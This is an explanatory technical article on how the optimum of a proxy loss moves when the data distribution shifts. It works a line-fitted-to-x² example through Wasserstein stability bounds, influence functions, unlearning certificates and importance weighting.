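# How the optimum of a proxy loss moves when the data distribution shifts

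## What does it mean for the optimum of a proxy loss to move?

A machine learning system learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly a model does on an example. Engineers often can't compute a loss that captures exactly what they care about, so they train on a proxy loss. This stands in for the true objective, which is the quantity they want to optimise but can observe only in part or not at all. Sometimes the stand-in is the label rather than the formula. For example, an annotator's rating may stand in for whether an answer is actually good, which makes the rating a proxy target. The optimum of a proxy loss is the model with the lowest average loss, so it depends on which examples are averaged. When the mix of examples changes, the optimum generally moves, even if the loss function stays the same.

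Proxy losses are common even in simple problems. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a classifier whose designers care about how often it makes a mistake, but minimise the hinge loss because it is more convenient to compute with. A proxy is harder to avoid when the goal involves human judgement. Nobody has a formula for driving safely and comfortably, so a developer may train a car to imitate human drivers, including their rolling stops. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the true objective as unobserved, and describes training as the pursuit of a reward that developers build from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checkers. The data distribution usually shifts in this setting, because annotators compare responses from one version of a model and training then produces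 another, which may write at lengths or in formats that were rare in the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "the alignment analogue of covariate shift". Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs while the relation of target to input stays the same.

The mathematics is older than this application. Perturbation theory in optimisation studies problems that depend on a parameter. In *Lectures on Parametric Optimization*, Still (2018) mainly asks whether there is still a minimiser near the old one after a small change in the parameter, and whether it moves continuously or even differentiably. In robust statistics, Peter Huber, Frank Hampel and others studied how much a few bad observations can sway an estimate. Their field supplied the influence function, the derivative of the optimum with respect to extra weight on one data point. Machine learning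 researchers studied the problem as learning under shift. As *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) recounts, Shimodaira showed in 2000 that an uncorrected maximum-likelihood fit gives the best model for the training distribution, which can differ drastically from the best model for the target distribution.

### The optimum map

Write z = (x, y) for an example with input x and target y, θ for the model's parameters, and ℓ(z; θ) for the proxy loss. If the examples come from a distribution P, the population risk is the average loss over the whole of P:

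R(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from P.

A learner has only a finite sample from P, so it minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over that sample. More data from P can shrink the difference between the empirical risk and the expected loss under P. It doesn't correct for a shift, because even a learner with infinitely many examples from P would end up with the optimum for P and not for another distribution.

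The optimum map assigns to each distribution its best parameters, θ(P) = argmin R(θ). Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) build their account of regression on this map in *Models as Approximations II*, where they treat a fitted slope as a feature of the data distribution that exists whether or not the model is correct. When the distribution changes from P to Q, the displacement is the distance between θ(P) and θ(Q). Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) observe in *Performative Prediction* that engineers usually respond to a shift by retraining. The displacement is how far the retrained model would end up from the old one if both training runs had ample data and reached their optimum.

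### A line fitted to a curve

Let the inputs be single numbers x, let the proxy target be s(x) = x², and let the model be a line through the origin, θx. The line cannot bend, so it cannot match the target everywhere. With half the squared error as the loss, the risk is

R(θ) = ½ E[(θx − x²)²].

The half is there only to cancel the 2 that differentiation brings down. The derivative with respect to θ is

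R′(θ) = E[x(θx − x²)] = θ E[x²] − E[x³],

which equals zero when

θ = E[x³] / E[x²].

Now let the inputs be uniform on the interval [0, a]. Then E[x²] = (1/a)∫₀ᵃ x² dx = a²/3, and in the same way E[x³] = a³/4, so

θ = (a³/4) / (a²/3) = 3a/4.

The best slope is 0.75 for a = 1 and 1.5 for a = 2. The target, the loss and the family of models are the same in both cases, and only the range of the inputs differs.

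The line that meets the curve at input x has slope x²/x = x. The formula for θ averages these slopes with weight x² on each, so inputs far from the origin count most, and spreading the inputs out raises the average. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula for any number of inputs, β(P) = E[XX′]⁻¹E[XY], where β is the vector of slopes, without assuming that the target is linear.

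The first-order condition for an optimum is R′(θ) = 0, meaning that the gradient of the risk is zero. If the risk is convex, so that its graph never curves downward, any point that satisfies this condition is a global minimum. The condition applies only to an interior solution, an optimum that touches no constraint, so the parameters can move slightly in any direction. Suppose the slope cannot exceed 1. With inputs on [0, 2], the best permitted slope is then 1. The derivative there is 4/3 − 2 = −2/3, so a steeper line would lower the risk if it were allowed. At such a boundary, we can say only that no allowed direction lowers the risk to first order.

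The optimum moves in this example because the target is curved. If the proxy target were 2x, the best slope would be 2 over any range of inputs. Buja and colleagues call a fit well-specified when its optimum does not depend on the distribution of the inputs, and they add that fits to real data are always misspecified to some degree. The degree can be hard to see from inside the training range. The best line has an average loss of only 0.00625 on [0, 1], but the best line on [0, 2] has an average loss of 0.1, sixteen times as much. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) makes the general point that a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range of inputs.

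### How large is a shift?

The joint distribution of inputs and targets factors as P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X), and researchers sort shifts by which part changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) both use three categories. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input goes with a different target. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

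Going from [0, 1] to [0, 2] is a covariate shift only because we stipulated that the target is x² throughout. A learner with data only from [0, 1] has no evidence about the target beyond 1, so it cannot tell a covariate shift from a concept shift there. Chen and Xia (2026) prove a version of this in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Once the new data include inputs from a region where the old distribution had no mass, the usual measure of concept shift can take arbitrary values. They instead compare targets across pairs of old and new inputs that lie close together. They find these pairs by optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another by moving mass as little as possible overall.

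Optimal transport also supplies a standard measure of the size of a shift. The Wasserstein-1 distance, or W1, is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. Moving each point x to 2x turns the uniform distribution on [0, 1] into the one on [0, 2], and the average move is 0.5. No plan has a smaller average, because the mean input has to rise from 0.5 to 1. So W1 is 0.5 for this shift, which moved the best slope by 0.75.

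For any two ranges [0, a] and [0, b], W1 is |b − a|/2 and the displacement is 3|b − a|/4, so the slope always moves by 1.5 times the size of the shift. A displacement is stable when it is at most a fixed constant times the size of the shift, and for this family of shifts the constant is 1.5. Shifts of another shape, such as a few inputs landing very far out, may move the slope by more than 1.5 times their size.

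Whether such a constant exists more generally depends partly on how sharply the risk curves around its optimum. This is measured by the curvature γ, also known as the strong-convexity constant. A step of length d away from an interior optimum produces a gradient of at least γd. In the example, the second derivative of the risk is E[x²] = a²/3, so γ is 1/3 for a = 1 and 4/3 for a = 2. Tilting the risk slightly by subtracting a term vθ moves the optimum by v/γ, which is 3v for a = 1 and 0.75v for a = 2. *Primal-Dual Stability in Local Optimality* (Benko and Rockafellar, 2023) cites the general result for smooth functions without constraints. Near a point with zero gradient, the minimiser stays unique and moves at most in proportion to every small tilt exactly when the curvature at that point is positive in all directions.

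Perdomo and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the loss has positive curvature at every data point. The running example doesn't satisfy this, because its loss is flat in θ when the input is 0. Its loss has positive curvature only on average over the data, but that is enough to make the optimum unique.

The other constant is the data-smoothness β, which limits how much the gradient of the loss can change per unit change in a data point. At a single input x, the gradient is θx² − x³. With θ = 0.75, it changes by at most 1.5 per unit of x on [0, 1] and by at most 9 on [0, 2]. The rate keeps growing with x, so no finite β exists unless the inputs stay within a bounded range. When both constants exist, the optimum moves by at most β/γ times W1.

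### A fixed model on new data

Most theory about distribution shift studies how a fixed model's error changes, rather than how the optimum moves. It bounds the model's error on the new data by its error on the old data plus a measure of the shift, as Chen and Xia describe. In the running example, the slope fitted on [0, 1] is 0.75. Using it on [0, 2] raises the average loss from 0.00625 to 0.475, and refitting lowers the loss to 0.1. So 0.375 of the loss comes from using the old optimum on the new data, and the other 0.1 remains because no line fits the curve exactly.

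A fixed model's error can stay the same while the optimum moves. The slope 1.5, which is best for inputs in [0, 2], has an average loss of 0.1 on both that range and [0, 1]. An engineer who watched only the error would see no change after a shift to the narrower range, although the best slope would have halved and refitting would cut the loss sixteenfold. The error can also change while the optimum stays fixed. If the target is 2x plus zero-mean noise that gets larger with x, spreading the inputs out increases the fixed model's error but leaves the best slope at 2.

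### The gap to the true objective

Displacement is the difference between the optima of one proxy loss under two distributions, so it doesn't involve the true objective. People often confuse it with the gap between the optimum of the proxy loss and the optimum of the true objective on the same data, perhaps because in both cases the model seems to have learned the wrong thing.

Suppose the designers wanted a line of slope 2. The proxy optimum misses that slope by 1.25 on [0, 1] and by 0.5 on [0, 2], so here the shift happened to move it closer to what they wanted. If the proxy target were the straight line x instead of x², the proxy optimum would be 1 under every distribution. Its displacement would always be zero, but it would still miss the slope the designers wanted by 1.

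Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a more realistic case, with two driving models that learn by imitating people. Model A is better at predicting how a human would steer on a wide road, where drifting a little left or right makes no difference, while model B is better in rare hazards. These hazards barely affect the average loss, so A can have the lower imitation loss and still be catastrophically worse at driving safely. They point out that this failure can persist even with no estimation or optimisation error, so more data from the same roads or a better optimiser may not fix it.

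They count the data distribution as part of the proxy, because a cow detector trained in grassy fields may fail on sand even with the right loss. Studying how the optimum moves requires separating the loss from the distribution, since only the distribution changes. The standard guarantees of learning theory cover a model's performance on new examples under the same loss and distribution used in training, so they don't bound the effect of using the wrong loss or of a shift in the distribution.

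## How far can the optimum move when the data shift a little?

A small shift moves the optimum only a little when the curvature γ is positive and the data-smoothness β is finite:

‖θ(P) − θ(Q)‖ ≤ (β/γ) · W1(P, Q).

A shift changes the gradient of the risk at the old optimum by at most β times the size of the shift. The optimum then moves until the gradient is zero again, and the larger γ is, the shorter that distance. Perdomo and colleagues prove the inequality as a step in proving a theorem about repeated retraining.

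### The proof

Let p be the old optimum θ(P), q the new optimum θ(Q), and R_P and R_Q the two risks. Both optima lie in the same closed convex set of allowed parameters, so the line segment between them does too.

Strong convexity of the new risk means that its gradient along this line grows by at least γ per unit of distance:

γ‖q − p‖² ≤ (∇R_Q(q) − ∇R_Q(p)) · (q − p).

Since q minimises the new risk, a small step from q towards p cannot lower it, so ∇R_Q(q) · (q − p) ≤ 0. Removing this term can only make the right-hand side larger:

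γ‖q − p‖² ≤ −∇R_Q(p) · (q − p).

In the same way, p minimises the old risk, so a small step from p towards q cannot lower that one, and ∇R_P(p) · (q − p) ≥ 0. Adding this term gives

γ‖q − p‖² ≤ (∇R_P(p) − ∇R_Q(p)) · (q − p).

The right-hand side compares the averages of one function, g(z) = ∇ℓ(z; p) · (q − p), under P and under Q. The dual form of W1 applies to exactly such comparisons. As Shames and Farokhi (2020), in *Online Stochastic Convex Optimization*, set out, W1(P, Q) is also the largest possible difference between the averages of a function under P and under Q, among functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The proof needs only the easy half of this fact: if mass travels a distance t, the value of such a function changes by at most t, so its average changes by at most the average distance travelled. Here g changes by at most β‖q − p‖ per unit, so

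γ‖q − p‖² ≤ β‖q − p‖ · W1(P, Q).

Dividing by γ‖q − p‖ gives the bound.

The bound also holds at a boundary because the proof uses the two first-order conditions as inequalities. Both terms are zero at an interior optimum and may be nonzero at a boundary, but they still have the sign the proof needs. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove a version that replaces the constraint with a convex regulariser that is the same before and after the shift. If the set of allowed parameters changes along with the data, that change alone can move the optimum.

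The proof needs weaker assumptions than those of Perdomo and colleagues. It requires curvature only in the risk, so it covers the running example, and it requires β only at the old optimum. Some curvature is necessary because without it, a tiny shift in the data can move the optimum from one end of the allowed range to the other.

Shames and Farokhi prefer W1 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of how much two distributions differ, which is infinite when one distribution has mass where the other has none. Stretching the inputs from [0, 1] to [0, 1.1], or by any smaller amount, puts some of them beyond 1 and makes the divergence of the new distribution from the old infinite. Shames and Farokhi's version of the bound limits how fast each component of the gradient changes with the data, instead of the gradient as a whole. It has an extra factor equal to the number of parameters,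 which makes it much weaker for large models.

### A case where the bound is exact

No constant smaller than β/γ would work for every problem. For example, if the learner estimates a mean with the loss ½‖θ − z‖², the gradient is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1, and the optimum is the mean of the data. Translating the whole distribution by a vector v moves the mean by ‖v‖. W1 is also ‖v‖, because the mass must travel at least ‖v‖ on average to move the mean that far, so the two sides of the bound are equal. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, use this loss with a Gaussian whose mean moves.

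A small change to the loss gives the same result for any pair of constants β and γ. If each data point is a single number z and the loss is (γ/2)θ² − βzθ, the gradient in θ is γθ − βz. The optimum is then β/γ times the mean of the data, so translating the data by v moves the optimum by exactly (β/γ)|v|.

### The running example

Suppose the range of inputs in the running example widens from [0, 1] to [0, 1.1]. The target is still x², so x alone identifies a data point. The average input rises from 0.5 to 0.55, so W1 is 0.05. The best slope rises from 0.75 to 0.825, a displacement of 0.075.

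For the bound, γ is the second derivative of the new risk, 1.1²/3 ≈ 0.403. At the old slope, the gradient at input x is 0.75x² − x³, which changes at the rate 1.5x − 3x². The rate is largest in size at x = 1.1, where it is −1.98, so β is 1.98. The bound is therefore

1.98 × 0.05 / 0.403 ≈ 0.245,

a little over three times the true displacement.

All of this slack comes from replacing the change in the average gradient, 0.03025, with β · W1, which is 0.099. The gradient rises with x below 0.5 and falls above it, so the effects of moving small and large inputs partly cancel. Using β · W1 leaves out this cancellation and applies the gradient's rate of change at x = 1.1 to every input.

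### Computing the gradient instead

An engineer who has the new data can skip that step and compute the gradient. The second line of the proof already gives

‖θ(P) − θ(Q)‖ ≤ ‖∇R_Q(θ(P))‖ / γ,

the norm of the new risk's gradient at the old optimum, divided by the curvature. In the example this is 0.03025/0.4033 = 0.075, exactly the displacement. It is exact because the risk is quadratic in a single parameter, so its gradient changes at the constant rate γ all the way to the new optimum.

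With several parameters, the bound can exceed the distance the optimum moves even when the risk is quadratic, because γ is the curvature in the flattest direction. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 100 in another. A gradient of size 1 in the second direction moves the optimum by 0.01, but the bound is 1. A Newton step corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, and it lands exactly on the new optimum of any quadratic risk without constraints.

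At a boundary, the formula still gives a valid bound, but the bound may not shrink with the shift. If the slope cannot exceed 0.7, then 0.7 is optimal on both ranges and the displacement is zero. The new gradient there is about −0.050, negative because a steeper line would fit better, and the bound is 0.125. This bound would be positive even if the data had not changed. Cutler and colleagues avoid this by using the difference between the new and old gradients at the old optimum, which is zero when the data stay the same. Their bound here is about 0.084, still above the true displacement of zero.

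The gradient bound is useful in machine unlearning, where an engineer wants to remove the influence of certain records from a trained model without retraining it. Deleting records is a small shift, from the full data to the retained data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) studies linear classifiers with a quadratic penalty on the weights, which gives the average loss a curvature of at least λ. In this set-up, if no record contributes a loss gradient longer than C, deleting one of n records moves the optimum by at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)). For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, C is 1, so with 10,001 records and λ = 0.01 the optimum moves by at most 0.02.

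Guo and colleagues correct the model with one Newton step, which is exact for least squares and leaves a small error for logistic regression. Their worst-case bound on the gradient remaining after the step grows as 1/λ², so they also derive a bound from the actual data and report that it is much tighter in practice. They warn that being close to the retrained model does not prove that the information is gone. If a weight could be non-zero only because of the deleted record, any non-zero value left in it reveals that the record was in the training data.

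Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, turn the gradient bound into a check that software runs before it releases a model. They compute an upper limit on the gradient over the retained data, including rounding error, and divide it by a lower limit on the curvature. The quotient bounds the distance to the exact retrained optimum, so the optimum itself doesn't have to be computed. The bound holds for any parameters the software produces, because the second line of the proof doesn't assume that p was optimal for the old data.

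Zhao and colleagues applied checks of this kind to four published unlearning methods. For one of these, which removes connections from graph data, the median certified error was 14.1% and the median actual error was 8.9%. For least squares with a quadratic penalty, they used a bound closer to the Newton step. In one test, the certificates from this bound were within about 1% of an independent reference for 95% of the models.

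Their experiments also show why the gradient has to be computed on the data that remain after deletion. A service that handles many deletions keeps running totals, which accumulate rounding errors. A model can then solve the equations stored in those totals perfectly and still be too far from the optimum for the remaining data. In a stress test, a check against the stored equations passed nearly all the models that should have failed, while a check against the remaining data passed none of them.

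A bound on displacement also limits how much predictions can change. In the running example, the prediction at x changes by at most |x| times the displacement. Zhao and colleagues note that a two-class linear classifier's decision on an input cannot change if the absolute value of the input's score exceeds the input's norm times the bound.

### What the displacement costs in loss

Near an interior optimum, the loss rises much more slowly than the parameters move. The gradient there is zero, so the first-order term in a Taylor expansion vanishes and the second-order term dominates. For the running example, the excess proxy risk of the old slope on the new data is exactly

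½ × 0.4033 × 0.075² ≈ 0.00113.

The shift from [0, 1] to [0, 2] produced ten times this displacement and about 330 times the excess, 0.375. Squaring the displacement accounts for a factor of 100, and the higher curvature on the wider range accounts for the remaining factor of 3.3.

At a boundary the first-order term may not vanish, so the excess risk can be proportional to the displacement. Even then, the excess is at most second order in the size of the shift, W1. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao show that a shift changes the gap in risk between any two parameter vectors by at most β times the distance between them times W1. The old optimum was no worse than the new one on the old data, so its excess risk on the new data is at most β · ‖p − q‖ · W1. By the main bound, this is at most (β²/γ) · W1².

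The same arithmetic makes the loss a poor guide to where the optimum is. If a training run stops with an excess risk of ε, its parameters can be as far as √(2ε/γ) from the optimum. With γ = 0.403 and ε = 0.001, that distance is 0.070, almost as far as the optimum moved in the example. An engineer who accepted any slope whose loss was within 0.0012 of the minimum would keep the old slope on the new data instead of retraining.

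A bound based only on loss values has the same weakness. Cutler and colleagues note that if the two risks differ by at most η at every allowed parameter, the optimum moves by at most √(4η/γ). In the running example, with slopes between 0 and 1, η is about 0.046 and the bound is 0.68. *Strong Convexity in Stochastic Programs with Deviation Risk Measures* (2018) treats decision problems whose cost can have kinks. Its stability bound grows with the square root of W1, and a distance between subgradients, which generalise gradients to functions with kinks, can replace it. The square root makes a large difference for small shifts, because dividing W1 by 100 divides the bound by only 10.

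### Near-minimisers of a surrogate

In *One-sided certification of surrogate near-minimizers*, Bounja, Achchab and Sakat (2026) consider a model that is trained to approximately minimise a surrogate objective G but judged on a target objective F. Training returns some point where G is within ε of its minimum m, and they ask how far F at that point can be above its own minimum F*.

It might seem enough to check that F is no higher than G wherever training could end up. Bounja and colleagues show that it isn't. On the interval [0, 1], let

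F(x) = 99x + x² and G(x) = 100 + (x − 1)².

Both functions have second derivative 2. The surrogate has its minimum at x = 1, where both functions equal 100, so the comparison shows no discrepancy. But the target's minimum is 0, at x = 0. Replacing 99 and 100 with larger numbers makes the loss arbitrarily large.

The missing information is the height of the surrogate's minimum. Let δ be the largest amount by which F exceeds the higher of G and F*, over all the points that training could return. Then the excess of F is at most

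δ + max(m + ε − F*, 0).

If F* is unknown, a proven lower bound on it can take its place. Without further assumptions, no better guarantee follows from this information.

Knowing the curvature can give a tighter bound. Bounja and colleagues work out the exact worst case when the curvature of both functions lies between two known limits. In their example, the limits are 1 and 4, the surrogate's minimum is 1 below the target's, ε is 1.5 and δ is 0.25. The general bound is 0.75, while the true worst case is about 0.43. But a small increase in δ, to 0.35, removes this advantage, because both are then 0.85.

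For a data shift, the surrogate can be the risk on the old data and the target the risk on the new data. An engineer with both datasets can then estimate δ. Bounja and colleagues do this on a grid of points in a one-parameter example, but a grid in high dimensions can require an enormous number of points. The obstacle is more basic if the target is the true objective, because δ then depends on values of that objective that the designers may be unable to observe.

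### Ridge regularisation

Since γ is in the denominator, adding curvature tightens the bound. Ridge regularisation does this by adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, which raises the curvature of the risk by λ. This penalty is the only dependable source of curvature for some losses, such as the logistic loss, which flattens out at extreme predictions. In a credit-scoring simulation with 18,357 records, Perdomo and colleagues used a penalty that supplies a curvature of about 0.054. They took β to be at least 2, so β/γ was at least 37, and the bound alone could not rule out a displacement 37 times the size of the shift.

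In the running example, the penalised optimum for inputs on [0, a] is

θ = (a³/4) / (a²/3 + λ).

The following values are for the shift from [0, 1] to [0, 1.1].

| Penalty λ | Optimum on [0, 1] | Optimum on [0, 1.1] | Displacement | β/γ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.825 | 0.075 | 0.245 |
| 0.12 | 0.551 | 0.636 | 0.084 | 0.231 |
| 1/3 | 0.375 | 0.452 | 0.077 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.237 | 0.050 | 0.115 |

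Adding a penalty of 1/3 lowers the bound from 0.245 to 0.190, but the actual displacement rises slightly, from 0.075 to 0.077, so a smaller bound does not imply less movement. The penalty shrinks the slope towards zero, but the effect is weaker when the inputs are more spread out, because the data then contribute more of the total curvature. The penalised slope is 50% of the unpenalised one on [0, 1] and about 55% on [0, 1.1]. It therefore rises both because the unpenalised slope rises and because the penalty shrinks it less.

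In this example, every penalty below about 0.37 increases the displacement. Larger penalties reduce it, and a large enough one would keep the slope close to zero and almost fixed. But the penalty also worsens the fit. Even with λ = 1/3, the average loss on [0, 1], not counting the penalty, is 0.030, nearly five times the lowest loss a line can reach.

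## In which direction does it move, and when does it stay put?

The β/γ bound limits how far the optimum moves but doesn't give the direction. For a small shift and an interior optimum, a first-order approximation gives both. The optimum moves by approximately minus the inverse Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the risk) times the change in the average gradient. If the average gradient at the old optimum is still zero on the new data, the optimum stays where it is.

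### The derivative of the optimum

Mix a small share ε of a new distribution Q into the old distribution P, which gives (1 − ε)P + εQ. The gradient of the risk is an average over the data, so it mixes in the same proportions. As long as the optimum θ(ε) is interior, it satisfies the first-order condition

(1 − ε)∇R_P(θ(ε)) + ε∇R_Q(θ(ε)) = 0.

Let H be the Hessian of the old risk at the old optimum p = θ(P), and let θ′ be the rate at which the optimum moves as ε grows from zero. Differentiating the condition at ε = 0 gives

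Hθ′ + ∇R_Q(p) − ∇R_P(p) = 0,

and if H is invertible,

θ′ = −H⁻¹(∇R_Q(p) − ∇R_P(p)).

To first order, the optimum moves by εθ′. The implicit function theorem justifies the differentiation. If the gradient is continuously differentiable and H is invertible, the condition has exactly one solution near p for each small ε, and it varies smoothly with ε.

The inverse Hessian affects both how far the optimum moves and in which direction, because the same change in the gradient moves it further in directions where the risk is flatter.

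If θ is constrained, the first line of the derivation no longer holds in general, because the gradient need not be zero at an optimum on the boundary. If H is singular, the last line fails, because the equation for θ′ has either no solution or infinitely many. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that H is often singular for neural networks.

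Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, use the formula to avoid retraining a model for every round of cross-validation. They factorise the Hessian once, and each new weighting of the dataset then takes about as much computation as one matrix-vector multiplication. They also prove that the error is at most a constant times δ², where δ limits how much the reweighting changes the average gradient and the average Hessian, so for small shifts, halving δ cuts this bound to a quarter.

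### Extra weight on one point

If Q puts all its mass on a single data point z, then θ′ is the influence function. The old average gradient is zero, so

IF(z) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; p).

Deleting a point has the opposite sign. By this formula, removing one of n examples moves the optimum by about H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; p)/n.

In the running example with inputs on [0, 1], the best slope is 0.75 and H is 1/3. The target at x is always x², so the influence function depends only on x:

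IF(x) = −3(0.75x² − x³) = 3x²(x − 0.75).

The line lies above the curve for inputs between 0 and 0.75, so extra weight there lowers the slope, while extra weight beyond 0.75 raises it, potentially by much more. The influence has a minimum of −0.1875 at x = 0.5, but it grows roughly as the cube of x for large inputs and is 15 at x = 2.

Now take 1% of the mass evenly from [0, 1] and move it to x = 2. The influence function predicts that the slope will rise by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. The exact new slope is

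(0.99 × 1/4 + 0.01 × 8) / (0.99 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 4) = 0.3275/0.37 ≈ 0.885,

a rise of 0.135. The mass travels only 0.015 on average, so the displacement is nine times W1. When the whole range stretched, it was 1.5 times W1.

### The second-order term

The prediction of 0.15 is too large because it uses the old curvature. The new point raises the curvature by 11%, from 1/3 to 0.37, so a smaller move brings the gradient back to zero. Dividing 0.15 by 1.11 gives the exact displacement of 0.135.

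*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) derives the corresponding term of the Taylor series. One part of the term comes from how the Hessian varies with the parameters and is zero for a quadratic loss. The other comes from how the Hessian changes with the data. Here the second part equals −0.11 × 0.15 = −0.0165, which corrects the prediction to 0.1335. The remaining error of about 0.0016 comes from the higher-order terms.

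Adding higher-order terms can make the prediction worse. If the 1% of mass lands at x = 10, the influence function predicts a rise of 27.75, but the true rise is about 6.96. The second-order term is about −83, so including it changes the prediction to a fall of about 55. The Taylor series no longer converges because the extra mass roughly quadruples the curvature. A Newton step that uses the new Hessian is still exact.

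### Fits that do not depend on the inputs

When the curvature is positive and the optimum is interior, the optimum stays put exactly when the average gradient under the new distribution is zero at the old optimum. This can happen even if the model fits badly. In the running example, any amount of extra data at x = 0.75 leaves the slope unchanged, because the line meets the curve there. Adding four points at 0.5 for every point at 1 also leaves it unchanged, because four gradients of 0.0625 cancel one of −0.25. An optimum that stays put under one shift may therefore still move under another.

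Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that least-squares slopes are the same for every distribution of the inputs if and only if the mean of the target is a linear function of the inputs. If the mean is linear, the best line is that function wherever the inputs fall. Conversely, if one line is best for every input distribution, the average gradient must be zero under all of them. This is possible only if the line matches the mean at every input, except inputs where the slope has no effect, such as x = 0 in the running example.

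The target 2x passes this test, but x² fails it. For the optimum to stay put, the linear function must also belong to the model family. If the target is x + 1 but the model is a line through the origin, the best slope on [0, a] is 1 + 1.5/a. This slope falls from 2.5 to 1.75 when the range widens from [0, 1] to [0, 2], whereas the slope for x² rises. A model with an intercept would fit x + 1 exactly on both ranges.

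*Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) builds its definition of a well-specified fit on this result and extends it beyond least squares. The optimum has to be the same only across input distributions that determine it, so a distribution with every input at zero is excluded. When a fit is well specified, the influence function at each input averages to zero over the targets that occur there, though a single noisy example can still have influence.

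Under this definition, whether a model is well-specified depends on both the loss and the data. A line fitted by minimising squared error is well-specified if the mean outcome is linear in the input, while one fitted by minimising absolute error needs the median to be linear, so the same data can satisfy one condition and not the other. Developers fit a reward model to human judgements and then use it as a proxy. If the model cannot represent those judgements, the fit also depends on the mix of examples.

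Ridge regularisation with a fixed penalty can make the optimum move even when the unpenalised optimum stays put. With the target 2x and a penalty of λ = 1/3, the optimal slope is 1 on [0, 1] and 1.6 on [0, 2], but without the penalty it is 2 on both. Buja and colleagues show that the optimum of a ridge fit to a linear mean stays put if the penalty scales with the second moments of the inputs.

Berk and colleagues describe how a misspecified fit can mislead an analyst. Suppose income depends on education through the same curve for men and women, but the two groups have different distributions of education. Straight-line fits then give different slopes because the groups lie on different parts of the curve, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that education pays off differently for men and women.

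Reweighting the data can reveal this kind of dependence. Buja and colleagues tried it on counts of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. For each explanatory variable, they refitted the regression repeatedly, each time giving extra weight to tracts near a different value of that variable. The coefficient on the percentage of minority residents was negative when tracts with low percentages got the extra weight and positive when tracts with high percentages did. A single fit to all the tracts doesn't show this change of sign.

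### Reaching the new optimum from old data

An engineer may know which inputs will become more common but have targets only for the old data. Under covariate shift, importance weighting can correct for the difference. Each old example receives the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the density of its input in the new data divided by its density in the old data. Then

E_P[w(x)ℓ(z; θ)] = E_Q[ℓ(z; θ)],

because the weight replaces the old input density with the new one, and the relation of target to input is the same in both. The weighted risk on the old data therefore has the new optimum θ(Q) as its minimiser.

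Suppose the inputs in the running example stay within [0, 1] but their density changes from 1 to 2x, so that large inputs become more common. The weight is then 2x, and the weighted fit has slope

E[2x · x³] / E[2x · x²] = (2/5)/(2/4) = 0.8,

which is the best slope for the new inputs.

Shimodaira introduced this correction for maximum-likelihood fits in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The density ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified and the sample is large, but equal weights are best when the model is correct. Ge, Tang and colleagues strengthen the second result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023). They prove that for a broad class of correct models, no algorithm improves on the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

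Importance weights matter less for more flexible models. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* analyses kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit curves as well as lines. With enough data, the fit approaches the best approximation under the chosen weights. If the model can represent the true function, any choice of weights gives that function. Otherwise the weights still matter, even for a very flexible model.

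### The cost and limits of weighting

Weighting makes an estimate noisier. The weights are squared in the variance formula that Ge and colleagues use, so a few examples with large weights can dominate. A common rule of thumb is to divide the sample size by the average squared weight to estimate the equivalent number of equally weighted examples. For the weight 2x, the average square is 4/3, so 10,000 examples are equivalent to about 7,500. If 20 independent inputs all shift this way, their weights multiply and the average square is about 315, so the same 10,000 examples are equivalent to about 32.

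*Stratified Learning* (2021) warns of this sharp rise in variance with the number of inputs. The average squared weight can be infinite, for example when the inputs are normally distributed and their variance doubles. Standard guarantees for weighted learning require it to be finite, but *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) says that this condition often fails in practice.

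The problem remains even when the weights are known exactly. *TILT* (2026) reports that in regression experiments with 1,024 labelled training examples, the error of exact importance weighting rose rapidly as the shift grew. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Smaller powers usually give a more stable fit, but they change the optimum being estimated. In the example above, λ = 0.5 leads to a slope of about 0.778, between the old optimum of 0.75 and the new one of 0.8.

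Reweighting can't supply data from a region the old distribution never reached. For the shift from [0, 1] to [0, 2], the density ratio is 1/2 everywhere on [0, 1]. A constant weight doesn't change the minimiser, so the weighted slope is still 0.75, while the new optimum is 1.5. No other weights can produce a slope of 1.5 either, because the best slope is a weighted average of the slopes x of lines from the origin to points on the curve, and on [0, 1] none of these exceeds 1.

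Computing the influence function requires the same missing information, because its value of 15 at x = 2 depends on the target there being 4. A correct model can supply it. If the target is 2x plus noise, data from [0, 1] are enough to estimate the slope for every range.

### When a small misfit becomes a large error

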